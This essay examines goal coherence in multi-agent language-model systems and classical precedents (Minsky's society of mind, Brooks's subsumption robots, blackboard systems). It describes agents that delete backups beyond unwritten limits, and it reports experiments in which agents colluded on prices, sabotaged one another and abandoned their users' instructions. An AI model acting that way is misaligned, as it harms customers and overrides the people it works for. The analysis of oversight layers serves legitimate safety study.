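# Whether goals stay coherent when intelligence is assembled from many subagents

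## What it means for a group of agents to have one goal

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program, or part of one, that chooses actions to carry out a task. Most agents today are language models, the technology behind chatbots, which engineers equip with instructions, a memory and tools for running code or sending messages. A multi-agent system is a group of agents that work on one job. The people who set up the group have a goal for it, but each agent works on its own task, and nothing guarantees that these tasks together will achieve the goal. The group may pursue that goal, pursue a different one, or act in ways that fit no single goal. Marvin Minsky, who described the mind as a society of simple parts, faced this problem before language models existed, as did Rodney Brooks, who built robots in layers, and the designers of "blackboard" programs, in which specialist modules shared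 one workspace.

Suppose a company sets up three language-model agents, a planner, a coder and a tester, and gives them a one-line instruction to cut its server bill. Everyone at the company takes for granted that no customer data may be lost, so nobody writes that down. Here, the *assigned goal* means what people asked for together with unwritten limits of this kind. Such limits are common. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a set of experiments from the company that develops the Claude models, gives the example of "buy me new shoes", a request with unstated limits on size, budget and timing.

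### How the agents are wired together

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) built a system broadly like the company's. Each agent has a model, a role, a set of tools and a list of the other agents it can reach, and some start with a task. The role is text that the model reads before anything else. The tester's might describe its job as checking whether the website still works after each change.

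Each agent also has its own context window, the text that a model can take into account when it produces its next step. The agents that Srinivasan and colleagues built share neither reasoning nor chat history, so one agent can learn what another has found only through a message or a file in a shared folder. This holds even when all the agents run on the same model, because copies with the same training don't automatically know about each other's work.

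Software called a harness keeps a queue for each agent. When a task or message arrives, the harness adds it to that agent's context and calls the model. The model replies with text or a request to use a tool, the harness carries out any request, and the exchange continues until the model has nothing more to do. The agent is then idle until something else arrives. The run ends when all the queues are empty or the time is up.

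In the server example, the planner is an *orchestrator*. It splits the task, a step called *task decomposition*, then hands the pieces to *subagents* (agents that are components of a larger system) and combines their results. *AOrchestra* (2026), a design in which the orchestrator creates its own subagents, defines an agent by an instruction, a context, a set of tools and a model. A subagent typically returns a short summary, any files it made and, if it failed, the error messages. The subagent therefore receives only a limited description of the assigned goal, and the orchestrator receives only a limited account of what happened. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), a guide for engineers, warns that critical details often disappear from the summaries after several handoffs.

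The planner might turn "cut the server bill" into "reduce spending on storage" for the coder and "confirm that the site passes its tests" for the tester. Neither message mentions the unwritten rule about customer data. A capable model may well apply the rule without being told, but only if it can recognize that the rule applies. A coder with a list of old storage volumes with meaningless names may not recognize that some of them hold backups.

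Other designs keep the goal elsewhere. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes a system in which subagents cannot talk to one another and instead write to a shared memory that only the orchestrator reads. At the other extreme, the shared-state systems in Anthropic's guide have no coordinator, and every agent reads a common store, acts on what it finds and writes back. With an orchestrator, the full goal may appear only in the orchestrator's context window, while the subagents work from a paraphrase. With a shared store, every agent can read the goal, but an agent may not be assigned to check the group's actions against it.

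Designs also differ in what determines when the system stops. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) contrasts systems that match each request to one of a few predefined tasks with orchestrator systems, where a language model determines how many calls to make. An instruction like "cut the server bill" has no natural end, so the model in an orchestrator system can keep making calls.

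### Three ways to lose the backups

A few weeks later the company needs a backup and finds none. Quite different histories could lie behind this.

In one of them, the planner sees that storage is the largest item on the bill and asks the coder to reduce it. The coder shortens the time the company keeps backups of its data. The tester's tests never read a backup, so they all pass. The bill falls, the planner asks for further savings, and after several rounds the group has deleted every copy of the data that no test reads. Nobody told any agent to delete the backups, yet the best forecast of the group's next move is that it will get rid of whatever costs money and can be removed without failing a test. This is an *emergent goal*, a goal that predicts a group's behaviour and that nobody gave to any of its members.

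Clear cases are hard to find outside thought experiments, but perhaps the nearest is a pricing game that Anthropic ran with three to eight agents as competing sellers, all with the same costs and each trying to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the experimenters removed every direct channel, the agents still matched prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic counts this as collusion, meaning coordination between agents that were supposed to compete. Equal prices alone would not prove collusion, because in the textbook version of this game, sellers with equal costs undercut one another until they all charge what the goods cost them. The argument therefore depends on how far the matched prices stayed above cost. Keeping prices up is also close to each agent's instruction to maximise its own profit, much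 closer than destroying backups is to saving money.

In the second history, the agents conflict. The coder deletes old copies to save money. The tester, whose role includes making sure that the company can recover from a crash, restores them. The coder sees that the bill has risen and deletes them again, and the company happens to check while they are gone. Each agent pursues a sensible task, but the group makes no progress. It lacks *arbitration*, a rule or mechanism that decides which agent prevails when they disagree. Without arbitration, the outcome can depend on which agent has stronger permissions or acted last. Anthropic produced a sharper conflict by telling three copies of the same model to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language, without telling any of them about the others. They sabotaged each other's work. People wrote the incompatible instructions in that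 experiment, whereas the conflict in the server example comes from how the planner split the task.

In the last history, the planner lists some storage volumes that look unused and assumes that the coder will check what is on them. The coder assumes that the planner has already checked. The tester looks at the website, as its role requires. One deletion goes through and removes the volume that held the backups. This is a case of diffuse responsibility, rather than a tug-of-war or a pattern, because each agent did its part but none checked the whole.

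Srinivasan and colleagues asked single agents and nine-agent teams to write a program that identifies hospital patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Averaged over five models, the single agents' programs caught about 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than the teams' programs did. The difference shrank to about 4 points after the analysis controlled for whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. On a second task, a news recommender, these steps explained the gap much less clearly. No program could meet both the safety target and the cost target in the experiment, so the scores show which target a team gave up rather than failure at a feasible task.

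One way to tell the histories apart is to restore the backups and watch what the group does next. A group with an emergent goal will delete them again, and if someone blocks the usual command, it may well find another way to make the same saving. A group in conflict will alternately delete and restore them. After a lapse of responsibility, the backups will probably remain, at least until another list happens to include them. The histories also need different remedies. A rule of arbitration would settle the conflict between coder and tester, but it would not prevent a deletion that all three agents agree on.

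### What "coherent" can mean

People who ask whether such a group is coherent may have any of several questions in mind, and the answers can come apart.

Asking whether a group has one goal may mean asking whether its choices are consistent. Suppose the group moves a company's website from large servers to small ones, then to rented space on someone else's machines, then back to the large servers. It pays a moving fee each time and calls each move an improvement. No ranking of the three options fits these choices. This can happen even if each agent's own preferences are consistent, depending on how the group combines them.

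They may instead be asking whether it is useful to treat the group as one agent, which depends on whether ascribing a single goal to the whole predicts what the group will do, including in new circumstances. Philosophers and computer scientists use the term *group agent* for a group organised so that it can be said to represent its surroundings, hold goals and act on them, and they have proposed formal tests for it. A group can be consistent without a common goal being a useful description of it. Three agents that each carry out a fixed chore every night will never contradict one another, but ascribing a common goal to them predicts nothing beyond the list of chores, and it will mislead anyone who expects the group to adapt when the chores stop working. A single goal can also help predict the behaviour of a group that is not perfectly consistent. Companies often contradict themselves, but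 their competitors still benefit from treating them as wanting market share.

The remaining question is whether the group serves the assigned goal. That is a matter of *alignment*, the agreement between what a system pursues and what its developers or users intend. From here on, *coherence* means only the degree to which a system's actions fit the pursuit of one consistent goal, whether or not people assigned that goal.

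The group that wiped out the backups step by step is coherent but misaligned. Let *c*(*x*) be the monthly bill for a server set-up *x*, and let *T* be the collection of set-ups that pass the tests. The group picks the *x* in *T* with the smallest *c*(*x*). Its choices are consistent because it ranks set-ups by a single number, so it can never prefer one set-up to a second, the second to a third and the third to the first. An outsider who knows the rule, the prices and the tests can also predict the next deletion as if one agent were choosing, without reading the group's messages. The group therefore passes on the first two questions, but it fails on the third because the company wanted the cheapest set-up that lies in both *T* and *D*, the collection of set-ups that keep all customer data.

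The two rules lead to the same set-up as long as the cheapest option in *T* is also in *D*. That could last for months, because the early savings might all come from switching off idle machines, which endangers nobody's data. A manager reviewing those months would see a well-organised group doing what the company wanted. The manager would have good evidence that the group was coherent, but almost no evidence about which of the two goals it was pursuing. The goals can be told apart only when they require different actions, and in this example that first happens when the data disappears.

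Something similar happened in a few of Anthropic's runs with the three rival programmers. Agents running on a recent model, Mythos 5, stopped fighting and agreed to hold a performance contest between the languages. The losers then handed the program over to the winner and abandoned their own users' instructions. The contest let the group act as one, but only by dropping two of its three assigned tasks. It is debatable whether this counts as misalignment. No outcome could have satisfied all three instructions, but a critic could object that the choice belonged to the users. In other runs, the agents called a truce and asked for a human to intervene, leaving the program unfinished so that people could decide.

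More coherence is not always an improvement. A tester that keeps restoring the backups makes its group less coherent and the customers' data safer. But this is only limited reassurance, because internal conflict does not always stop a large group from pursuing a bad goal for a long time. Human organisations are full of such conflict and still regularly pursue goals for decades.

### Why the question is practical now

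Groups of agents have become very large. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports a proof about the equations of fluid motion from a group of about 10,000 concurrent agents. The agents working on the problem produced the proof 88 hours after the first of them started. They sent 2.7 million messages, more than eight a second, which is far too many for a person to follow. In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Martin and colleagues (2026) describe 1,000 agents that took 28.7 hours to reproduce a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The researchers imposed only a structure of one lead and 999 helpers, and the agents worked out the rest through a shared database.

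Software could check both groups' finished proofs line by line, whether or not any agent felt responsible for the whole. The company's three agents lack this advantage, because no program checks for "and don't lose anything we care about" unless someone thinks to write one. Success in mathematics is therefore weak evidence about jobs whose limits stay unwritten. Large groups are also still expensive. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* reports that they typically use three to ten times as many tokens, the units of text that models process, as a single agent on an equivalent task, and advises using them only when the benefit is clear. But Mollick (2026) observes in *The Dot and the Swarm* that agents have learned to organise work among themselves, which he had expected people to have to design for some time yet. A company may therefore soon own a group of agents whose organisation nobody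 at the company chose.

Several kinds of evidence help explain what such groups do, each in a different way. The classical systems were simple enough that their designers could trace how arbitration produced the whole system's behaviour. Mathematicians can prove that some ways of combining preferences must fail whatever the agents are made of, but only under the theorem's assumptions. Formal tests for group agency define "goal" in a way that an observer can check.

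Experiments can isolate the effect of grouping agents if they include a comparison with a single agent. *Towards a Science of Collective AI* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a comparison for performance, dividing a group's score by the best score that a single agent reaches with the same total budget. If the ratio is 1, the group has gained nothing from collaboration, however impressive its results look. Goals need the same kind of comparison. If a single agent with the same model and instructions would also have deleted the backups, the fault lies in the model or the instructions, not in the grouping. Investigations of real incidents rarely have a single-agent run to compare against, but they do show how groups behave when the data belongs to actual customers.

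## Minsky's society of mind and Brooks's layered robots

The conflict between the coder and the tester has old precedents. In 1986 two researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published different answers to how one machine can act when its parts favor different actions. In his book *The Society of Mind*, Marvin Minsky proposed rules by which the simple parts of a mind compete for control. Rodney Brooks settled most of the conflicts between his robot's layers in advance, by the way he wired them together.

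### Builder and Wrecker

Minsky came to the problem through robotics. In the late 1960s he, the mathematician Seymour Papert and their students built a machine with a camera and a mechanical hand that copied structures made of children's blocks. Singh (2003) recounts in *Examining the Society of Mind* that the machine needed hundreds of small programs, with names like Move, See and Grasp, and that no single method worked well alone. Other programmers had written software that played chess or proved theorems, but Minsky recalls in Edge's *Smart Machines* that nobody had good ideas about how to combine such programs into one machine. He presents *The Society of Mind* as his attempt at an answer.

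Minsky's agents are far smaller than today's language-model agents. The book's *Glossary and Bibliography* defines an agent as any part or process of the mind that is simple enough to understand by itself. An *agency* is an assembly of parts, considered for what it can accomplish as a unit. Singh compares an agent to a subroutine. No agent is intelligent, so any intelligence has to come from how they are organised.

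In *1.4 The World of Blocks*, Minsky imagines a child's mind with an agent called Builder that makes towers. Seen from inside, Builder is also an agency. It moves nothing itself but turns on Add, which turns on Find, Get and Put, and so on down to the agents that move the fingers. In *3.3 Hierarchies*, Minsky compares Builder to a high-level executive, far removed from the subordinates who produce the final product. An orchestrator is in a similar position, but it must describe each piece of work in words, while Builder only has to turn on the right agents.

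Children also like to knock towers down, so *3.1 Conflict* introduces Wrecker. When there is nothing to smash, Wrecker activates Builder to get a tower. At some height the two conflict, because Wrecker would knock the tower over and Builder would add another block. The simplest policy would leave the decision to Wrecker, which started the job. Minsky thinks a more realistic picture has another agent, Play-with-Blocks, above both. Play-with-Blocks has to beat Play-with-Dolls and Play-with-Animals to gain control, and all three belong to Play, which competes with Eat and Sleep.

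While Builder and Wrecker are deadlocked, the conflict moves up to the agent above them, Play-with-Blocks. It grows weaker and less able to suppress its rivals, the agents for playing with dolls and animals. If the deadlock continues, Play weakens too, and Eat or Sleep may take over. Minsky calls this the *principle of non-compromise*. The book's definition, reproduced in an MIT course page's *Glossary of Terms*, is that the longer an agent's subordinates stay in conflict, the more status the agent loses among its competitors.

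This rule ends a conflict without resolving it. No agent works out whether the tower is tall enough, and the child goes to lunch. That is sensible for an animal, because inaction can harm it. But the rule also lets a low-level agent make its own superior lose control by never yielding. It favors Wrecker over Builder, too. Builder needs control for as long as a tower takes to build, while Wrecker needs it only for one kick, so a brief lapse in arbitration helps Wrecker much more. The coder that deletes backups has the same advantage over the tester that restores them, because the tester can't restore anything once the last copy is gone.

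For the contest between immediate rivals, Minsky proposed *cross-exclusion*, in which every agent in a group sends inhibiting signals to all the others. A toy calculation shows the effect. Let two agents have activity *a* and *b*, and let each one's activity fall at every step by a fraction *k* of the other's:

*a*′ = *a* − *kb*  and  *b*′ = *b* − *ka*.

Subtracting gives *a*′ − *b*′ = (1 + *k*)(*a* − *b*), so the gap widens at every step while both agents weaken. With *k* = 0.2 and starting values of 10 and 9, the weaker agent reaches zero at the eighth step, leaving the other in sole control. Cross-exclusion keeps the child from reaching half-heartedly for a doll and a block at once, but it amplifies any lead, even one due to chance.

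### Managers, censors and the missing program

Some disputes between agents need an answer, and for these Minsky relied on managers. What he called Papert's principle holds that crucial steps in mental growth depend on new ways to administer existing skills, as well as on new skills. His example draws on a famous test in which someone pours water from one glass into a taller, thinner one and asks a child which holds more. One agent, Tall, favours "more", and another, Thin, favours "less". Minsky (1988), in *Papert's Principle*, an extract from the book, adds an administrator called Appearance without changing Tall or Thin. Appearance reports "more" when only Tall is active and "less" when only Thin is active. When both are active it reports nothing, and another agency can then answer based on what happened to the water instead of how it looks.

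Singh interprets non-compromise similarly. On his account, when two agents give conflicting answers, a manager treats the conflict as a sign that the problem needs reformulating and brings in a third agent with a different perspective, rather than averaging the answers or weighing them against each other. This is much more demanding than sending the child to lunch, because the manager needs a way to find the right third agent.

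Minsky also gave the mind parts that only prevent things. A *suppressor* blocks a dangerous action, while a *censor* blocks the mental activity that usually comes before it. In the server example, a suppressor would block the command to delete a backup, while a censor would stop the planner from treating unlabelled volumes as possible savings. The suppressor is easier to build because commands are easier to recognise than trains of thought, but it leaves the plan intact. Singh reports Minsky's suggestion that such negative knowledge could be most of what people know, although it rarely shows because an avoided mistake leaves nothing to see. The company's unwritten rule about customer data is an example.

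Very little of this became a working system. Singh found few attempts to implement much of the theory, despite the book's popularity, and attributes this partly to the way Minsky scatters the mechanisms through the text, in fragments and at different levels of detail. The block-building robot inspired the theory but did not test it. The book therefore shows that a mind without a central ruler can be described, but not that the mind it describes would work. A programmer, for example, would have had to choose how quickly a divided agency loses status. If it loses status very quickly, the child never finishes a tower, and if it does so very slowly, the child gets stuck, unable to act. The programmer might have discovered that no single rate works for both building towers and responding to hunger.

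### A robot in layers

Brooks had a working robot. When he started, according to *On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998), most researchers thought that a mobile robot needed a sensing system, a planning system and an execution system. Information passed from one system to the next, so the robot could do nothing until all three existed. In *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (1986), Brooks divided the work by behaviour instead. Each layer adds a competence to those below it, and the robot works in a modest way as soon as the first layer is in place. Brooks called this a *subsumption architecture* because higher layers can take over, or subsume, the roles of lower ones.

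Layer 0 keeps the robot from touching things. Twelve sonar sensors measure the distance to nearby objects. A module called Collide sends a halt signal to the motors if something is dead ahead. Another, Feelforce, treats every detected object as a source of repulsion and adds the repulsions together. A third, Runaway, turns the robot away when the total becomes significant. With this layer alone, the robot found a large empty space and stayed there until something moved towards it. Two people could herd it almost anywhere, even through doors and between rows of disk drives.

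Layer 1 makes the robot wander. The Wander module picks a new heading every ten seconds or so, and the Avoid module adjusts that heading to steer around obstacles. Layer 2 makes the robot explore by looking for a distant place that seems reachable and driving to it. Brooks listed further levels, up to reasoning about the behaviour of objects, but in 1986 he had built only layers 0 and 1 and most of layer 2. Layer 2's vision software was unfinished, so the robot used sonar to find open corridors.

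Brooks debugged each layer and then never altered it. A new layer takes control through two kinds of extra wire. A wire that *suppresses* ends at a module's input, where it blocks the usual messages for a set time and substitutes its own. A wire that *inhibits* ends at a module's output and blocks messages without replacing them. The lower layer keeps running and gets no signal that anything has interfered. If the higher layer produces nothing in time, the block expires and the lower layer's messages get through again, so the robot falls back on simpler behaviour instead of stopping.

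### An obstacle interrupts exploration

Suppose layer 2 has chosen a spot at the far end of a room. The Pathplan module stores it as an angle to turn and a distance to travel, and sends a heading to Avoid. That message suppresses the random headings from Wander, so the robot explores instead of wandering. Then a person steps into the robot's path.

Feelforce now computes a push away from the person. The pull towards the destination is **h**, and **f** is the sum of all the repulsions, each falling off with the square of the distance. Avoid sends the robot in the direction of **h** + **f**, which usually leads roughly towards the destination but curves round the obstacle. This command suppresses the one from Runaway, which depends only on **f** and would send the robot back the way it came. If the person comes too close, Collide halts the motors, and no wire that Brooks describes can block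 that signal. Another module adds up the robot's actual movements, and Pathplan uses the total to correct its headings. In Brooks's trials, the robot detoured round people who walked in front of it and still reached its original destination.

In this episode, exploration replaces wandering, obstacles modify exploration, and the combination of the two replaces running away, so the priorities don't form a simple list with safety at the top. Only the halt signal always prevails, because Brooks ran no wire to it from the higher layers.

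Sometimes the conflict leaves the robot stuck. A sonar error can lead it to choose a destination on the other side of a wall. It drives up to the wall until the pull toward the destination and the push away from the wall nearly cancel. Avoid ignores any movement that would take less than a second, so when **h** + **f** is small it sends nothing, and the robot sits still. After a few seconds, a module called Whenlook, which monitors whether the robot is busy, starts a search for a new destination. This comes close to implementing non-compromise with only a timer, since the current activity loses control when a deadlock lasts too long.

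The robot's trials lasted only a few hours, in a laboratory and a machine room. It hit nothing, though Brooks notes that the moving obstacles were deliberately kept slow.

### Where the goal is

An observer would probably say that the robot is trying to explore without bumping into things. That description predicts its behaviour well, but no module represents this overall goal. Pathplan stores a destination, but only as an angle and a distance, and no module compares the value of arriving with the risk of a collision. Brooks weighed them himself when he decided which wires would suppress which messages. The overall goal is implicit in how he ordered the layers of the robot, which he describes as a "system of agents each busy with their own solipsist world".

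Jonathan Connell, in Brooks's laboratory, took this further with a robot called Herbert, which wandered through offices, picked up soda cans and brought them back to its starting point. Its modules sent each other no messages and stored nothing for longer than three seconds. A fixed order of priority determined which of them drove the motors. When the wheels stopped in front of a can, the arm's module detected that they were still and started moving the arm. The hand closed when something came between its fingers, so a person could also hand Herbert a can. Observers tended to think the robot planned routes and built maps, but it did neither.

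So a group can be coherent even if its parts share no goal and barely communicate. But it stays coherent only in situations the designer foresaw. When two people herded Brooks's robot through a door, it went where they wanted, and an observer would have been wrong to think it was interested in the next room. The robot also could not correct a bad ordering, because it held no statement of the goal to check the ordering against. And a rule that is clear at each moment can still produce aimless behaviour over time. While wandering, the robot sometimes overshot into places where Runaway moved it out again. In some corners, Wander and Runaway could repeat this indefinitely, much as the coder and the tester take turns with the backups.

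### What a fixed order cannot weigh

Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, accepts much of Brooks's case. Layers can handle activities such as jigsaw puzzles, which take sharp eyes but hardly any reasoning, because the shapes show whether a piece fits and a correct piece never spoils a later move. Kirsh argues that layers fail when the right action depends on something the robot can't currently perceive, as when it has to take precautions, predict what others will do or follow advice. A host who makes tea has to know how many guests there are, whether there are enough cups and how to get the tray safely to the parlour. Reflexes can do the pouring, but Kirsh thinks the rest requires concepts, which let a system recognise what different things have in common and reason about things that are absent.

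Kirsh's argument about desires bears most directly on how a layered robot arbitrates among its activities. The robot chooses like a person who opens the refrigerator and lets the contents and the strongest appetite decide. But Kirsh would happily swap a dismal breakfast for a voucher for a five-course lunch, a choice that requires weighing present hunger against taste and future pleasure. A strict order of priority doesn't allow such trade-offs. If hunger ranks above diet, the slightest relief of hunger outweighs any amount of damage to the diet. If diet ranks above hunger, the slightest benefit to the diet outweighs any amount of hunger. A robot with many desires therefore needs some way to deliberate about them, which Kirsh thinks also requires concepts.

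Kirsh had written most of this by early 1988, and later work on robots addressed part of it. Maja Mataric's robot Toto explored offices, recorded the landmarks it passed and could find its way back to any of them. Its map was spread across a network, with a separate piece for each landmark, rather than held in a central module. To send Toto somewhere, a higher layer activated the piece for that place. The activation spread from neighbour to neighbour until it reached the robot's current position, where it indicated which way to go. Layers could therefore deal with places out of sight. They did less to solve the problem of desires, since Toto chose among several active destinations by heading for the nearest, which ranks them only by distance.

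Ralph Hartley and Frank Pipitone reported a more practical problem in 1991, after using subsumption to control a simulated aircraft. A new layer works by interfering with the internal workings of older ones, so its designer has to understand them, and a change near the bottom can upset everything above it. Brooks acknowledged the same year that interactions can grow more complex as layers accumulate. He wrote that nobody could yet say whether the approach would scale to arbitrary complexity, but that this was also true of conventional artificial intelligence. Many robot builders chose the three-layer hybrid named in Gat's title. Reactive behaviours run at the bottom, a sequencer in the middle turns them on and off, and a planner at the top reasons about goals, which are once again represented in a form that a program can inspect.

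### Activation and votes

Other researchers kept the independent modules but replaced the fixed order. In 1989 Pattie Maes, who worked with Brooks at MIT, designed a network in which priorities change as the system runs. Each behaviour has a list of the conditions it needs and the changes it makes. Activation flows to behaviours that fit the current circumstances and to those that would achieve a current goal. A behaviour that can't run yet passes activation to others that could supply its missing conditions, so if a thirsty robot has no cup, activation flows from drinking to fetching a cup. Behaviours that would undo one another's conditions weaken each other. The most active behaviour that can run takes control once its activation exceeds a threshold, and the threshold falls if no behaviour exceeds it. The robot seems to follow a plan even though nobody wrote one, but the designer still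 has to set the numbers that determine how much goals count relative to current circumstances, and these are hard to choose in advance.

Brooks added this general kind of activation to his later robots. He and Maes also had a six-legged robot learn when each leg's behaviours should be active, using a switch on its belly that signalled when the robot had sunk to the floor. It walked reliably after about 20 trials per leg, which took a minute or two.

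Julio Rosenblatt preferred voting to fixed priorities because fixed priorities discard information. The winning module issues one command, and the system ignores the other modules' preferences, even if the winner's second choice was nearly as good and would have suited every module. In the system he developed for autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s, each module *i* gives every possible command *c* a score *v*ᵢ(*c*) between −1 and +1. An arbiter multiplies each score by the module's weight *w*ᵢ and picks the command with the largest total, *V*(*c*) = Σ *w*ᵢ*v*ᵢ(*c*).

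Suppose a vehicle has an obstacle ahead and a destination on the right. The module that avoids obstacles has a weight of 4, and the module that seeks the destination has a weight of 1.

| Command | Obstacle module | Destination module | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | +1 | −1 | 3 |
| Straight on | −1 | 0 | −4 |
| Right | +0.8 | +1 | 4.2 |

Under a fixed order, the obstacle module would choose left and the vehicle would drive away from its destination. The vote selects the safe turn that also makes progress. But suppose the designer later adds five minor modules, each with a weight of 1, and all five score straight on at +1 and both turns at −1. The totals become −2 for left, +1 for straight on and −0.8 for right, and the vehicle drives into the obstacle. The designer can prevent this by giving the obstacle module a weight that the others can never outvote, but that partly restores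 the fixed order. The sum also assumes that a score of 0.5 means the same thing from every module. A single designer can ensure this, but where nobody can, the impossibility results about voting become relevant.

Toby Tyrrell's 1993 doctoral thesis compared several such schemes in one simulated animal, which had to find food and water, stay warm, escape predators, return to its den at night and mate. Tyrrell scored each scheme by how often the animal mated in its lifetime. The best was his own extension of a design by Rosenblatt and David Payton. In that design, each need passes activation down to every action that would serve it, and only the actions at the bottom compete, so the animal can flee from a predator in a direction that also leads to water. Maes's network did badly. Its conditions were either true or false, so it could represent whether a cup was in the hand but not the difference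 between slight hunger and starvation.

Later work weakens this evidence against non-compromise. Joanna Bryson reported in 2000 that a scheme with a fixed hierarchy and scripted sequences did at least as well in Tyrrell's world as the scheme that had won there. In 2007 Frederick Crabbe compared the best possible compromise with pursuing one goal at a time, and found that compromise had a surprisingly small advantage in his simulations. He suspected that it helps more with broad choices, such as where to forage, than with single movements. The arbitration rule may therefore matter less than how well it fits the task. The experimenters could make these comparisons only because they had a single measure of success, which the company with the server bill lacks.

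### From wires to messages

Of these methods, the fixed order has the clearest descendant in systems of language-model agents. Like Brooks's halt signal, a permission layer that refuses every command to delete a backup, whatever the agents conclude, is strong because no other part can override it. It is also just as narrow, since a coding agent that cannot delete a backup may still be able to shorten the time the company keeps it.

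Something like Whenlook would be useful here too. A small program could count how often a group deletes and restores the same files and, past some limit, pass the dispute to a person without needing to understand it. Minsky imagined such a part, which he called a B-brain. It has no connection to the outside world and watches another part of the mind for signs of trouble, such as getting stuck in a loop.

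The main difference is that the classical parts could not communicate in language. The modules in Brooks's robot exchanged simple signals such as headings and forces, and often lost them. These signals could not carry an argument from Wander that an obstacle was harmless. Minsky regarded agents as too simple to understand one another's languages. The nearest thing to persuasion in his book is a trick he describes playing on himself. When he was falling asleep over a problem, he imagined that a rival was about to solve it, and anger kept him awake. In his terms, Work could not switch off Sleep, so it switched on Anger, which could. But this depends on an existing connection between Anger and Sleep.

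Language-model agents can make new connections by writing to each other. The coder can tell the tester that the old volumes are obsolete duplicates. The tester reads this message in the same context window as its role, and may decide that the company no longer needs the volumes to recover from a crash. Saving money would then take priority over keeping data, even though no permissions had changed. The rival programmers in Anthropic's experiment went further. They agreed on a contest, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions. Brooks could work out his robot's priorities from its wiring diagram, but the priorities of a group of language-model agents depend on what the agents write as well as on which agents can write to which.

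## Blackboard systems and distributed problem solving

Some classical systems did let their parts influence one another through what they wrote, though in a notation much stricter than English. In a *blackboard system*, specialist modules post partial results in a shared store, and each module builds on what the others have posted. Researchers at Carnegie-Mellon University worked out the design for Hearsay-II, a program they developed from 1973 to 1976 to answer spoken questions about a collection of computer science abstracts. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, 1980) describes how it worked. No module could understand a sentence alone, so something else had to direct their work towards that goal.

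### From sound to sentence

Interpreting speech is uncertain at every step. If a listener can't distinguish "tell" from "till" or "rings" from "brings", there are four possible phrases. Hearsay-II kept competing interpretations together on the blackboard as *hypotheses*. Each hypothesis had a label (such as a syllable or a word), a start and end time in the recording, and a credibility rating from 0 to 100. The blackboard had several levels, from short segments of sound up to whole phrases, and links recorded which hypotheses supported which.

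Erman and colleagues called the specialist modules *knowledge sources*. Each had a condition, which described the hypotheses it could work on, and an action, which added hypotheses or changed existing ones. For example, one turned segments into syllables and another checked phrases against a grammar. No knowledge source called another directly. Instead, when a new syllable appeared on the blackboard, monitoring software added the word-finding module's action to a list waiting to run.

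In one example, Hearsay-II processed a 2.25-second recording of the question "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?" It cut the recording into segments, proposed syllables and matched them against its dictionary, producing 90 candidate words. Only four were correct: "are", "by", "and" and "Feldman". Another knowledge source joined neighbouring words into sequences that could serve as starting points. The best were "are" at the beginning of the question, rated 97, and "and Feldman" at the end, rated 90. Two wrong ones, "eight" and "Shaw and Marvin", were rated 85 and 75.

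The grammar allowed 292 words after an opening "are", and the sound ruled out 277 of them. Of the remaining 15, "Reddy", the surname of one of the system's builders, scored highest at 85, while the correct word, "any", scored 65. A program that always took the best next word would have continued from "are Reddy". Hearsay-II worked from the other end of the question instead, where "Feigenbaum" fitted in front of "and Feldman" with a rating of 80. That was lower than the rating for "Reddy", but the system also favoured longer matches, and "Feigenbaum" covers much more of the recording.

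The system then tried words in front of "Feigenbaum", including "about", "cite" and "not", and got furthest with "by". One word that could precede "by" was "any", and "are any" was already on the blackboard, so the system merged the two pieces into a complete sentence with a rating of 85.

It kept searching, because "are Reddy" still had a rating of 91. It discarded several dozen hypotheses that were unlikely to grow into a better sentence, then pursued the rest. "Are Reddy" grew into "are Reddy cited by", but the only word the grammar allowed next matched the sound very poorly. "Are Hugh" and "are you" did no better, so the system accepted the correct sentence.

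The system chose "any" over "Reddy", even though "any" never scored higher as a word, because only "any" could form part of a complete sentence. Unlike Brooks's layers, which had a fixed order, the modules did not need to be ranked. Their hypotheses competed to explain the same stretch of sound, and the system chose between them using evidence from the rest of the sentence.

### Where the purpose sits

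At any moment, many more actions were waiting than the computer could run. A *scheduler* ran the one with the highest priority, which was an estimate of how much the action would help the system to recognise the whole utterance. The scheduler calculated each priority from a description of the hypotheses that had triggered the action, a rough forecast of what the action would change on the blackboard, and the best hypotheses so far in each part of the recording. It gave less weight to any of these best hypotheses that went too long without becoming part of a larger one. The knowledge sources that did the interpreting only had to respond to hypotheses of the right kind.

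Two experiments show how much depended on the scheduler. In one, the researchers removed the priorities and ran every action whose condition was met, round after round. The word error rate rose from 29 to 48 percent, and processing took more than twice as long. In the other, they made the system work from left to right instead of starting wherever the evidence was strongest, and the error rate rose from 33 to 53 percent. This required only a trivial change to a "policy" knowledge source, which controlled how many words the word-finder posted and where.

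Still, the scheduler held only part of the system's purpose, because one module computed the credibility ratings and another decided when to stop. The scheduler prioritised whatever had high ratings, so if a programmer had rigged the ratings to favour sentences about Reddy, it would have directed work towards those sentences just as efficiently.

A scheduler also needs reliable ratings. An earlier version of Hearsay-II let the scheduler choose freely among sounds, syllables and words too, which did more harm than good. On average, the correct word ranked only about fourth or fifth against some 20 rivals for the same stretch of sound. The final version therefore processed the lower levels in a fixed order and chose freely only once it had sequences of words.

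In the final trials, Hearsay-II had a vocabulary of 1,011 words and was tested on 23 new utterances from one speaker. It got the meaning wrong in 9 percent of them, or about two sentences, and at least one word wrong in 19 percent. HARPY, a program from the same university, did better on the same task. It got the meaning wrong in 5 percent of sentences and used about a third of the computing. HARPY used hardly any separate specialists during recognition. Its builders had compiled the grammar and pronunciations into one network of 15,000 nodes, and a simple search looked for the path that best matched the sound. Because the search took little computing, HARPY could keep doubtful candidates for longer.

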